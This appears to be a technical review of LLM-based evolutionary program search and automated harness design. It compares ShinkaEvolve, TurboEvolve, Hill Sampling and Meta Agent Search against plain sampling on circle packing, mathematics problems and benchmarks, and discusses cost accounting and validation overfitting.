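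Pelleriti and colleagues also found repetition that comparing whole programs can miss. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five iterations before. This happened in all four systems, so ShinkaEvolve's filter does not prevent it. Some of this repetition is harmless, because short lines recur in almost any code, but the share grew over the course of 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that the searches increasingly returned to discarded code. A filter that checked new code against deleted lines might help, as might a prompt that listed those lines.

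### A record packing after 150 evaluations

On the packing of 26 circles, Lange and colleagues report a score of 2.63598 after about 150 evaluated programs, just above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586.

The winning program starts from a spiral of circles, with some placed in the corners and along the edges. It then alternates between a gradient-based optimiser, which moves the circles to the nearest good arrangement, and *simulated annealing*, which shifts single circles or rotates whole rings of them. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end. These techniques are all standard, and ShinkaEvolve's contribution was to combine and adjust them over a series of edits.

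The evaluator's tolerance of 0.000001 cannot explain the lead of 0.00012 over AlphaEvolve, because reducing every radius by 0.00000001 makes the packing exactly valid and lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.00000026. A separate search with an exact evaluator also beat AlphaEvolve, reaching 2.635978, but it needed more evaluations, so the tolerance made the search easier.

The figure of 150 counts evaluations, not cost. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that the run cost about $12, or 8 cents per generation. CodeEvolve's run with an open-weight model needed more calls to pass AlphaEvolve's score but cost half as much. Evaluations cost almost nothing in circle packing, so CodeEvolve's run is arguably more efficient for that problem.

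The starting program also affects the result. ShinkaEvolve's original one already placed the circles in rings and computed the largest possible radii for given centres, and its prompt described what good and bad packings look like. Gideoni and colleagues reran the system three times in each of several configurations. With the original program and a plain prompt, one of the three runs reached 2.63598. All three reached it with the original program and prompt, as did all three with the plain prompt and a minimal program that started from a fixed layout of tiny circles. The score therefore seems reproducible, but a partly developed starting program can make the search less reliable unless the prompt compensates. The speed is harder to confirm, because a typical $20 run in their experiments lasted 500 to 800 generations. They also note that the systems whose published evaluation counts were compared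 with ShinkaEvolve's used different prompts, so some of its advantage may come from the information it was given.

### Results outside circle packing

The 2025 ICFP programming contest provides evidence from a problem that Sakana AI did not choose. Teams had to map an unknown maze from ambiguous clues. Team Unagi translated the clues into a logic problem for a standard solver and used ShinkaEvolve to improve the translation. Lange and colleagues report that 320 trials, costing about $60, cut the solving time for 24-room mazes from 127 seconds to 13 and made 30-room mazes feasible. The team won the contest. The speedup is large for the price, but people designed the overall solver and chose which part to evolve, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to the win.

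ShinkaEvolve also ran for 50 generations on each of ten optimisation problems from AtCoder, a competitive programming site, starting from the best programs of another AI agent. Scores rose by 2.3% on average, and on one problem the gain would have moved the program from fifth place to second. Most of the changes stayed close to the original algorithm. The published settings for these runs list no embedding model, so the novelty filter was apparently off. The search for mathematics harnesses ran without the bandit. ShinkaEvolve's results therefore do not all come from the same combination of mechanisms.

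### The ablations

Lange and colleagues tested which mechanisms matter by replacing them one at a time on the circle-packing task. Neither the caption nor the discussion of these experiments gives the number of runs used for each curve. This is a serious gap, because reruns by Gideoni and colleagues show that two runs of the same search can differ widely.

| Mechanism | Alternatives | Reported result |
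|---|---|---|
| Weighted parent selection | Hill climbing; always editing the starting program | Weighted selection did best. Hill climbing began well but soon stopped improving. |
| Bandit over several models | Fixed, equal use of the models; GPT-5-nano alone | The bandit did best, followed by equal use. |
| Novelty filter with embeddings | No filter | The filter gave a substantial gain. |
| Second judge in the filter | Embeddings only | The judge added a marginal gain. |

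The parent-selection result fits the reasoning behind the rule, but the comparison leaves out the power law, which might have done as well with a moderate α. Always editing the starting program did worst. However, the comparison covers only one task, and Gideoni and colleagues found simple sampling competitive with ShinkaEvolve at equal cost.

The caption describes the bandit's advantage over equal use of the models as slight, while the text describes it as significant. The data are plotted curves, and neither passage gives a final score, a margin of error or a statistical test, so "significant" has no statistical backing and the caption's wording is safer. One would also expect a slight gain from this set-up. Dividing 150 proposals among five models leaves about 30 per model, and edits that fail to improve on the baseline earn nothing, so the bandit has little data for ranking the models.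 The bandit's larger advantage over a single model, GPT-5-nano, is weak evidence for bandits, because GPT-5-nano is small and cheap, and a mixture could beat it simply by including stronger models.

The novelty filter has the strongest reported effect. The judge adds little, which suggests that most rejected proposals were obvious near-copies. It would be useful to know how many proposals the filter rejected and how many of those would have scored well. Finding the second number requires running the rejected programs, which would be easy to do in a one-off experiment on a task that needs little compute, such as circle packing.

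### How repeated model edits converge

A novelty filter is of little use if the language model rarely repeats itself. The repetition that Gurkan and colleagues found in chains of edits without selection depends heavily on the prompt and the model.

The main experiment gave a language model 50 wordings of the same basic instruction to change a program. Each wording was tried on three starting programs of different sizes, which gave 150 chains of 300 edits. As a control, random subtree mutation ran 150 chains from the same three programs. The random chains visited about 270 different programs each and 143 different skeletons (control-flow outlines). The typical language-model chain visited about 10 skeletons, and 71% of the language-model chains visited fewer than 100 different programs. Most of their apparent variety was small substitutions inside the same few skeletons, so a search could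 produce plenty of textual novelty and almost no algorithmic novelty.

Four of the instructions then went through 30 repetitions each, all from the same starting program:

| Instruction | Different programs, average | Different skeletons, average |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
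| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The model explored about as widely as random mutation with the first instruction, but with the last, most chains spent all 300 edits inside one or two outlines. Repetitions of the same instruction gave similar counts, so the differences are not just luck. Asking for exploration seems to help, but an instruction's wording doesn't reliably predict its effect, because some nearly identical instructions produced very different results. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running such a chain without selection before a compute-intensive search, to check that the prompt and model keep producing new forms.

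Models differed even more. With the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs and a single skeleton in 300 edits, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 different programs (counting the starting program) and 225 skeletons. Turning on reasoning increased variety for both models that had the option. Each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Models that often wrote invalid code also got more retries, which may have affected their variety.

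Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the five models in ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run, but the result does not carry over directly. The experiment used a tiny special-purpose language, whereas ShinkaEvolve's models edit Python and are given scores, several other programs and a list of recommendations. The study also examined only the programs' structure, and programs with the same structure can behave very differently. Still, the result gives a plausible reason why the novelty filter had such a large effect. In many chains each edit undid the last, and a filter that compares proposals with the archive catches this immediately. The filter can only reject programs, however, and if the next request is identical, the model may well write the same program again. ShinkaEvolve reduces this risk by varying the model, the type of edit, the example programs and the sampling temperature, which controls how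 random the model's output is.

### Asking for several candidates at once

Another way to avoid repetition is to show the model the alternatives it has already written. In an ordinary search, each call has no access to what other calls have produced from the same parent. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which builds on OpenEvolve, asks the model for K different programs in a single reply, with a probability for each. The probabilities serve only to encourage variety, and the evaluator still determines which programs survive.

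Generating several candidates in one call also saves money, because the prompt, which contains the parent program, examples and instructions, is billed on every call. If the prompt costs c and writing one candidate costs w, then K separate calls cost K(c + w), while one joint call costs about c + Kw. With K = 5 and a prompt that costs as much as one candidate, the total falls from 10 units to 6. The evaluator still has to run every candidate, so the cost of evaluation doesn't change.

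Each island adjusts its own K, which starts at 5 and can be 1, 3, 5 or 7. If three calls in a row add nothing new to the archive, K rises by 2, and if all three add something, K falls by 2. An island that is stuck therefore searches more widely, while one that is making steady progress avoids generating surplus candidates. When programs from earlier runs are available, TurboEvolve can also group them by embedding and start each island from a different group, with a few strong programs shared between them. ShinkaEvolve's islands have to develop such differences on their own.

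Yang and colleagues compared TurboEvolve with OpenEvolve, LoongFlow and PartEvo on five mathematical problems and three tasks that involved speeding up GPU code. They used two Gemini models, ran every combination five times, and gave all systems the same budget for model calls. TurboEvolve's top score was the highest in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and model. When evaluating the same number of programs as OpenEvolve, TurboEvolve needed 73.3% fewer calls and cost 71.3% less on average, and its final scores were better in 13 of the 16 cases. On circle packing with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 800 programs cost $1.12 with TurboEvolve and $22.51 with OpenEvolve.

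To test whether writing candidates together also makes them better, Yang and colleagues replaced each joint call with K separate calls that had the same parent and examples. On the uncertainty inequality problem, both versions evaluated almost 800 programs. The joint version averaged 0.331 and the separate one 0.347, where lower is better. Seeing the other candidates seems to help the model write more useful ones, although this comparison covers only one problem and one model.

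In 495 circle-packing calls that each requested seven programs, the first program improved on its parent in 9.1% of cases, while at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. The first two programs in a reply often failed, but gave the largest gains when they worked. The last two were valid more often and brought smaller gains. Only 1.9% of pairs from the same reply were near-duplicates by a count of changed characters, which doesn't show whether two programs used the same algorithm.

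Adjusting K mainly made the search faster. With the adaptive rule, the search needed about 212 programs to reach a packing score of 2.635, compared with 369 for a fixed K of 3 and over 550 for a K of 5 or 7. The final average scores were almost identical, between 2.63576 and 2.63598. In another test, the same default settings averaged only 2.6351, so scores can vary more between sets of runs than between rules.

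The comparisons do not include ShinkaEvolve. TurboEvolve's adaptive version reached 2.6359 after about 212 programs, and ShinkaEvolve reached its record after about 150. But the two searches used different models and prompts, which alone could explain the gap.

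## Whether evolution beats plain sampling at equal cost

TurboEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and similar systems are mostly compared with one another, so a win for one of them does not show that the task needed evolution. The language model might have written the final program on its first attempt, or the program's score may come from expert hints in the prompt or a formulation of the problem that made good solutions easy to reach. To show that the search helped, an experiment has to keep the model, hints and formulation the same and compare evolution with independent sampling, which generates many programs from scratch and keeps the best. The result may still depend on the model, since *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that a model's basic ability is distinct from its skill at improving programs inside a search.

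### Four meanings of equal cost

Both sides must also spend the same amount, and there are several ways to count it:

| Both sides get equal | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|
| Proposals (programs written and scored) | The length of the prompts, which are much longer in evolution |
| Tokens (text the model reads and writes) | The cost of running the programs, and price differences between models |
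| Money | Waiting time |
| Wall-clock time | How many machines run at once, which helps sampling because its attempts don't depend on one another |

The right unit for comparing evolution with plain sampling depends on which resource is scarce. If scoring a program means training a neural network for a day, the prompts cost almost nothing by comparison, and it is fair to give both methods the same number of proposals. In circle packing, where scoring costs almost nothing, that rule favours evolution because it ignores evolution's more expensive prompts.

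If each fresh sample reaches some target with probability p, then N samples reach it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.01, a single sample succeeds 1% of the time. Suppose one evolutionary edit uses as many tokens as six fresh samples, which is close to the ratio in the measurements below. At least one of six samples succeeds 5.9% of the time, so an edit must be about six times as likely to succeed as a single sample to match sampling.

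Evolution can beat plain sampling on the same token budget when a solution takes several steps. Suppose the target needs two separate improvements, and each turns up in 1% of attempts. A fresh sample must contain both, which happens once in 10,000 attempts. Evolution can keep the first improvement while searching for the second, so 200 proposals have a 60% chance of finding both. The same number of tokens produces 1,200 fresh samples, which have an 11% chance. If one improvement is enough, however, 200 proposals succeed 87% of the time and 1,200 samples almost always do.

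### Twenty dollars per problem

In February 2026, Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple baselines $20 for each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. All three used Gemini 2.5 models and the same plain prompts. One baseline was independent sampling. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, has the model write 20 programs, shows it three random ones that ran successfully, asks for 20 more, and starts again from scratch after ten such generations. It builds on earlier programs but doesn't select them by score.

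| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling | AlphaEvolve, for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
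| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| 16 points, distance ratio (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88927 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| 26 circles (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

By Gideoni and colleagues' count, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and conditioned sampling did so on six, with two ties in each count. Independent sampling won two problems outright and lost five, so the table does not show that plain sampling performs as well as evolution. Conditioned sampling won four and lost three, which shows that scores like ShinkaEvolve's do not require its rules for choosing parents and models and for rejecting near-copies. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the close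 results could easily change with more runs. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

The team then compared both sampling methods with AIDE, a code-evolution system built for machine-learning competitions. They used ten such competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one graphics card for each. Conditioned sampling did better than AIDE on six of the ten, and independent sampling on only two. New programs almost never ran at the first attempt, so the team let both sampling methods debug each program until it worked, which means that even these simple methods depended on feedback here.

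The last comparison used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a benchmark of hard optimisation tasks from AtCoder contests. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. But 50 programs is a short run for an evolutionary search, and the scores can mislead because they come from the same public test cases that guide the search. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored ALE-Bench runs on private cases, two of four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

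### What the prompt and the formulation contribute

In the circle-packing reruns, ShinkaEvolve reached the record in all three runs with the expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three runs from the same starting program without them. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt to the baselines, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and conditioned sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. They suspect that the hints correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. Independent sampling found the record packing within 1,000 samples when it was given an exact routine for computing the largest radii. These results undermine claims of sample efficiency that compare published evaluation counts from systems with different prompts.

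How a problem is formulated can matter more than which search method is used. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. The two cannot both become and stay non-negative too close to the origin, and the task is to find a function that gives a tight upper bound on the inequality's constant. AlphaEvolve's formulation builds the function from four polynomials of a standard family. With it, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to keep the arithmetic stable and allowed eight of them. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482, which makes the total improvement over 0.3523 about twenty times as large as the first one.

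Narrowing a problem has the opposite effect. When no circle's radius could exceed 0.1, all three methods stopped at the same packing score, 2.514. A new mathematical bound is therefore weak evidence for the search method that found it, since other methods might have found it with the same formulation. People chose the formulations in these experiments. A search that found a better one by itself would deserve much more of the credit.

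### Six samples for the price of one proposal

Comparing methods at equal cost does not show what the money was spent on. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues counted every token in 600 logged runs. The runs tested three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks using GPT-5 mini, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each combination of system and task. For comparison, the team drew 8,000 independent samples per task.

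One proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, while one sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as a sample, because an evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, and both grow during the run. Tokens per proposal also differed between systems by up to 1.9 times on the same task, so comparing two evolutionary systems at equal numbers of proposals can give one of them almost twice the compute.

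The team then removed programs that cheated the evaluator and compared the best scores at equal token counts. The table gives evolution's score divided by sampling's, with the range across the three systems. Two smaller sets of runs repeated the comparison with other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
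| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast (sending data to many places cheaply) | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM (scheduling language-model requests) | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution and sampling scored within 5% of each other on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and system, with sampling slightly ahead on one of these. On the other three pairs, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23 to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think the problem allows a long series of improvements, so that editing a good program continues to produce better ones.

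So evolution's lead over sampling at equal proposals does not justify using it. But comparing them at equal tokens instead changed the scores surprisingly little. Evolution's average lead was 9% at equal proposals and 7% at equal tokens. Giving sampling six times as many attempts hardly helped, because its scores had already levelled off. The last doubling of the number of samples improved the circle-packing score by 0.00%, and even the Cloudcast score by only 3.6%. Evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, at about a fifth of the tokens in its logs, so its lead would probably be bigger with a larger budget.

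A lead of under 5% can also be large on some tasks. If the evolved circle packings scored close to 2.636, a 4% lead puts sampling at about 2.53, roughly the score of the simple grid with one extra circle squeezed in. By comparison, AlphaEvolve beat the previous record by less than 0.1%. GPT-5 mini with independent sampling was far from a record, and more samples would not have helped. A stronger model can close most of that gap, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it reached 2.632 by sampling in the $20 experiment.

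Evolution's lead also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, transaction scheduling and PRISM, it averages about 2% with GPT-5 mini but 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fair test with one model therefore can't establish how much evolution would help with another.

### Keeping only the best program

Evolution differs from independent sampling mainly in that it builds on good programs and keeps an archive of many different ones. Hill Sampling also builds on good programs but doesn't keep an archive. The model writes a batch of edits to the best program so far, the evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring result becomes the next starting point if it scores at least as high as the current one. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) tested this method in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* in September 2026, using open-weight models on three mathematical problems.

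On circle packing, Hill Sampling reached 2.635983085 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, which took under five hours on eight GPUs. This beat the best earlier published score by less than 0.00000001, so the achievement is matching that score with such a simple setup. On Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, where lower is better, it reached 0.380898, between AlphaEvolve's 0.380923 and TTT-Discover's 0.380876. On sums and differences of sets, it did no better than ordinary repeated sampling, and both scored well below AlphaEvolve.

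On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding features such as diverse parents, separate populations, and several good programs in one prompt, but none brought a significant gain. They matched the methods by number of model replies rather than tokens, and ran three seeds (independent repetitions) for each main comparison.

Hill Sampling's success seems to conflict with ShinkaEvolve's ablation, in which hill climbing soon got stuck. Batch size may explain the difference. If 1% of edits improve the current best program, a round of 512 edits has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one improvement, while a search with only 150 proposals in total has far fewer chances to escape a dead end. Hill Sampling uses many more proposals than ShinkaEvolve's record run. Its success shows that strong results don't require an archive, but it isn't evidence against evolution in the broader sense,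 because Hill Sampling itself consists of variation and selection.

A much larger experiment supports the doubts about archives. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 versions of the harness, meaning the search procedure around the model. It starts from a greedy method much like Hill Sampling and adds the components of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover one at a time. The tests covered three mathematical problems and four open-weight models, with over 3.1 million model replies in total.

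The complete OpenEvolve recipe had an estimated 3% chance of beating the greedy method on at least 7 of the 12 combinations of model and problem, the lowest of any version. The best version, which edited the top program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise, had a 91% chance, but its advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the 30 versions tested. No fixed procedure reliably beat the greedy method, and some additions that helped on one combination hurt on another. These results contradict the claim that one elaborate recipe suits every problem. The experiment did not test independent sampling, so it doesn't show whether selection beats sampling at equal cost.

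Gupta and colleagues suggest choosing the procedure during the search. In a simulation based on their logs, they started twelve procedures, dropped the weakest after a quarter, a half and three quarters of a run, and finished only one. This scored 85.75% on average, compared with 84.35% for spending the same budget on five full greedy runs.

### How much depends on the run

Many published comparisons use only one to three runs per method. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026), by the group that later counted tokens, used 40 runs to check how reliable such rankings are. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last of three systems when each had a single run, but first when each could keep the best of 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with a single run, but EvoX led with the best of 40. These reversals show that a single run per system can't reliably rank evolutionary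 systems. They also weaken the $20 comparison, which had one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

The best way to split a budget also varied between methods. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. OpenEvolve's split is partway to independent sampling, because the search restarts from scratch 35 times.

In EvoTrace, a dataset of run logs collected by Pelleriti and colleagues, the best program after 100 iterations was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on AtCoder problems. Most proposals were on dead-end branches, and some edits restored lines that the same lineage had already deleted.

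This contradicts the view that evolution steadily accumulates improvements over a long run, but it does not show that sampling wastes less. A model that starts from scratch rewrites the same familiar lines in nearly every program, and EvoTrace has no independent samples for comparison.

### Where editing pays

Some direct comparisons favour evolution. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used ShinkaEvolve to speed up programs for least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear formula to data. On two tasks, the evolved solver ran 1.15 and 1.16 times as fast as the best of 200 independent samples. However, Lange is one of ShinkaEvolve's creators, and the comparison matched the number of programs, not the number of tokens. The advantage may also reflect random variation between runs, because on one task two evolutionary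 runs of 100 generations produced a slower solver than independent sampling, while one run of 200 generations produced the fastest.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares prompting and evolution on programs for mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run and ten runs per method. Prompting alone gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving. The token study showed the same levelling-off. This pattern suggests that evolution's advantage grows with the budget, at least until evolution also stops improving.

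AlphaEvolve's kissing number is harder to interpret. It found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592 and the $20 runs found only 402 to 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to write such a construction directly instead of extending known ones, so iterative methods should have an advantage. But ShinkaEvolve is iterative and did worst. The gap shows that small budgets do not reproduce all of AlphaEvolve's results. It does not establish that evolution made the difference, because AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and its set-up probably contained more expert knowledge. Larger budgets do not necessarily favour complex systems. Gideoni and colleagues point to later work on proving open theorems, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

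*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to separating the value of editing programs from the value of keeping an archive. Xu, Han and colleagues gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about $4, on each of ALE-Bench's 40 problems. They committed to their predictions in advance and scored the final programs on hidden test cases. They tested independent sampling, their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, and *independent refinement*, which writes a program from the problem statement, revises it over a few turns using its test results, and then starts again from scratch.

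| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve adaptation | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |

Independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve scored about the same, as in several of the earlier comparisons, but refinement beat both by more than 130 points. Examples from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which left enough tokens for only 27 programs, and each program also brought less improvement. Xu and colleagues' own system, FlashEvolve, adds a shared best program, early stopping and notes to the refinement loop. It scored 1,542, so these additions did not measurably help.

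Refinement won with only six turns per attempt, and the best programs in EvoTrace were a similar four to six edits from their starting points. Short chains of edits may give most of the benefit of evolution on problems like these. That may not hold for the Heilbronn problem, where improvement continues for longer, and the ALE-Bench results don't cover searches in which each evaluation costs far more than the prompt.

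## Evolving the harness around a model

Designing a harness is a search in which each evaluation usually takes far more compute than the prompt, because the evaluator has to run an agent on a whole set of tasks, often several times. The score is also noisy, because a language model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a circle packing gets the same score every time. This noise can affect the outcome as much as the search method does.

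### What a harness contains and what it can change

Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessForge*, divide a harness into planning, action and memory. Planning covers how the agent splits up a task, when it revises its plan and when it stops. Action covers the tools, the roles given to different model calls and the order in which the calls run. Memory covers what the agent writes down, looks up, shortens and shows to the model again. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, state the goal of harness search as finding

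H* = argmax over H of E[r(τ, x)],

where H is the harness, x is a task, τ is the record of the fixed model's run on x inside H, and r is the score of that run.

The weights determine how the model responds to a given text, while the harness determines which texts the model receives and what happens to its replies. A harness can give the model a file it would otherwise have missed, run its code and return the error message, or run the same question ten times and take the most common answer. It can't make the model respond better to the same text. If a fact isn't in the weights and no tool or document supplies it, rearranging the calls will not help much. Hu and colleagues suspect that this is why their harnesses gained little on graduate-level science questions.

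*Pass@k*, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, can help test whether a harness extends a model's abilities. A harness that only makes good answers more frequent raises pass@1 but not pass@64, because 64 attempts without it would probably have found those answers. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a harness selected for GPT-OSS-20B on three new classification datasets. The harness's pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than the basic harness's on all three. Its pass@1 was slightly higher on two of them, but its pass@2 was already lower. Here the harness seems to have narrowed the range of answers without adding new ones.

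Prompt optimisation is a smaller search that rewrites the instructions but leaves the control flow unchanged. Hu and colleagues compared their harness search with OPRO, a prompt optimiser. Harness search scored 53.4% against OPRO's 30.6% on school mathematics and 79.4 against 69.1 on reading comprehension, but the two methods scored within about two points of each other on general knowledge and science.

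Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can teach the model new behaviour. For small models, it may work better than searching for a harness. Chen and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. On tasks that query a film database, the best of five harness searches reached 45%, the best fine-tuning method reached 64%, and their combination of the two reached 76%. On ToolHop, a test of long chains of tool calls, a harness from Hu and colleagues' method scored 40.0%, slightly below the 41.0% the agent scored before any search.

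### Meta Agent Search

In Meta Agent Search, a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o acted as the meta agent and designed harnesses that ran the cheaper GPT-3.5. Its instructions were to design an "interestingly new" agent. Its prompt also contained the whole archive of agents with their scores, a description of the benchmark, examples of common coding mistakes, and a framework of under 100 lines with functions for calling a model. The meta agent replied with the reasoning behind its design, a name, and a Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. It then reviewed the design twice, and if the code crashed during evaluation, it had up to five chances to repair it.

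The archive started with hand-designed harnesses, including *chain-of-thought*, which asks the model to reason before it answers, and *debate*, in which several copies of the model discuss one another's answers. Every new harness joined the archive, whatever its score. A run lasted 25 or 30 iterations.

One benchmark was ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The harness had to write a program for the rule and could test it on the example pairs. In outline, the best harness works like this:

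```
write 5 programs independently
keep those that solve at least one example pair
for each program kept:
    collect 1 general review and 3 expert reviews
    rewrite the program 3 times using the feedback
show the best 3 programs to the model and ask for a final one
```

This takes up to 5 + 5 × (1 + 3 + 3) + 1 = 41 model calls per puzzle. The harness scored 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed harness, which sampled only five answers and combined them, so the extra calls may explain part of the gain. To remove redundancy from the feedback, the code splits the text into words and keeps each distinct word once, in arbitrary order, which leaves the model to revise its program from a jumble of words. A search that selects only on scores can keep such a flaw as long as the harness does well overall.

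On the other benchmarks, the search used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions, except for science, which had 32 and 166.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed harness | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 34.6 |

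The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points, except on reading comprehension, where they are under ±1 point. The gains on reading comprehension and mathematics are therefore clear, but the other two could be noise.

The mathematics harnesses also worked on other tasks. The best scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of school problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed harness. They also beat the hand-designed harnesses on reading comprehension, but not on science. Hu and colleagues then moved the three best ARC harnesses from GPT-3.5 to stronger models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one reached 48.3%, but the other two scored about the same as the best hand-designed harness, at 39%. The harness that ranked first with GPT-3.5 ranked last with every other model. Its lead may have been luck, since the three scored within a point of one another with GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues also used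 test scores to select the harnesses, which somewhat inflates the GPT-3.5 results on ARC.

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether the archive helps. They ran the search three ways with the same two models, showing the meta agent every earlier design (as in the original method), only the seven hand-designed starting harnesses, or the seven best designs so far. Averaged over four benchmarks and three runs, the best starting harness scored 49.0 on the test questions. Showing every earlier design raised this to 52.2, showing only the starting harnesses to 55.9, and showing the seven best to 55.2. The original archive therefore did worse than designing each harness independently, from the starting harnesses alone. El and colleagues recommend showing the best designs, which gave the highest scores on the training questions, but on the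 test questions this did no better than showing only the starting harnesses.

### Seven calls for a competition problem

ShinkaEvolve also searched for harnesses, using the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, answered every question three times with each harness. Lange and colleagues allowed at most ten model calls per question and ran the search for 75 generations.

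The winning harness makes seven calls to the same model. The first three are "experts" that differ only in their prompts and solve the problem independently at a temperature of 0.7. One is prompted to work step by step, one to look for patterns, and one to think like a computer scientist. The next three calls, at a temperature of 0.1, each review one solution, test its claimed patterns on several examples and correct mistakes. A final call at temperature zero reads all the solutions and reviews and writes the answer. If this step fails, the harness takes a vote among the reviewed solutions.

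Lange and colleagues report that this harness beat majority voting on the 2024 problems. It also improved results on the 2023 and 2025 problems and with three stronger OpenAI models.

### Picking the luckiest harness

Gideoni and colleagues compared this harness with ones from Meta Agent Search and from independent sampling, which wrote 50 harnesses. All three searches used the 2024 problems for validation, and the team tested the winning harnesses on the 2025 problems. Each one scored more than 10 points lower on the test than in validation. Majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer, dropped by only about 5 points and scored higher than all of them on the test.

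A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose it has 50 harnesses that all have a true accuracy of 30%, and it scores each on 90 answers. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of a score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 90) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The highest of 50 values from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The luckiest harness would therefore appear to score about 41%, 11 points above its true accuracy.

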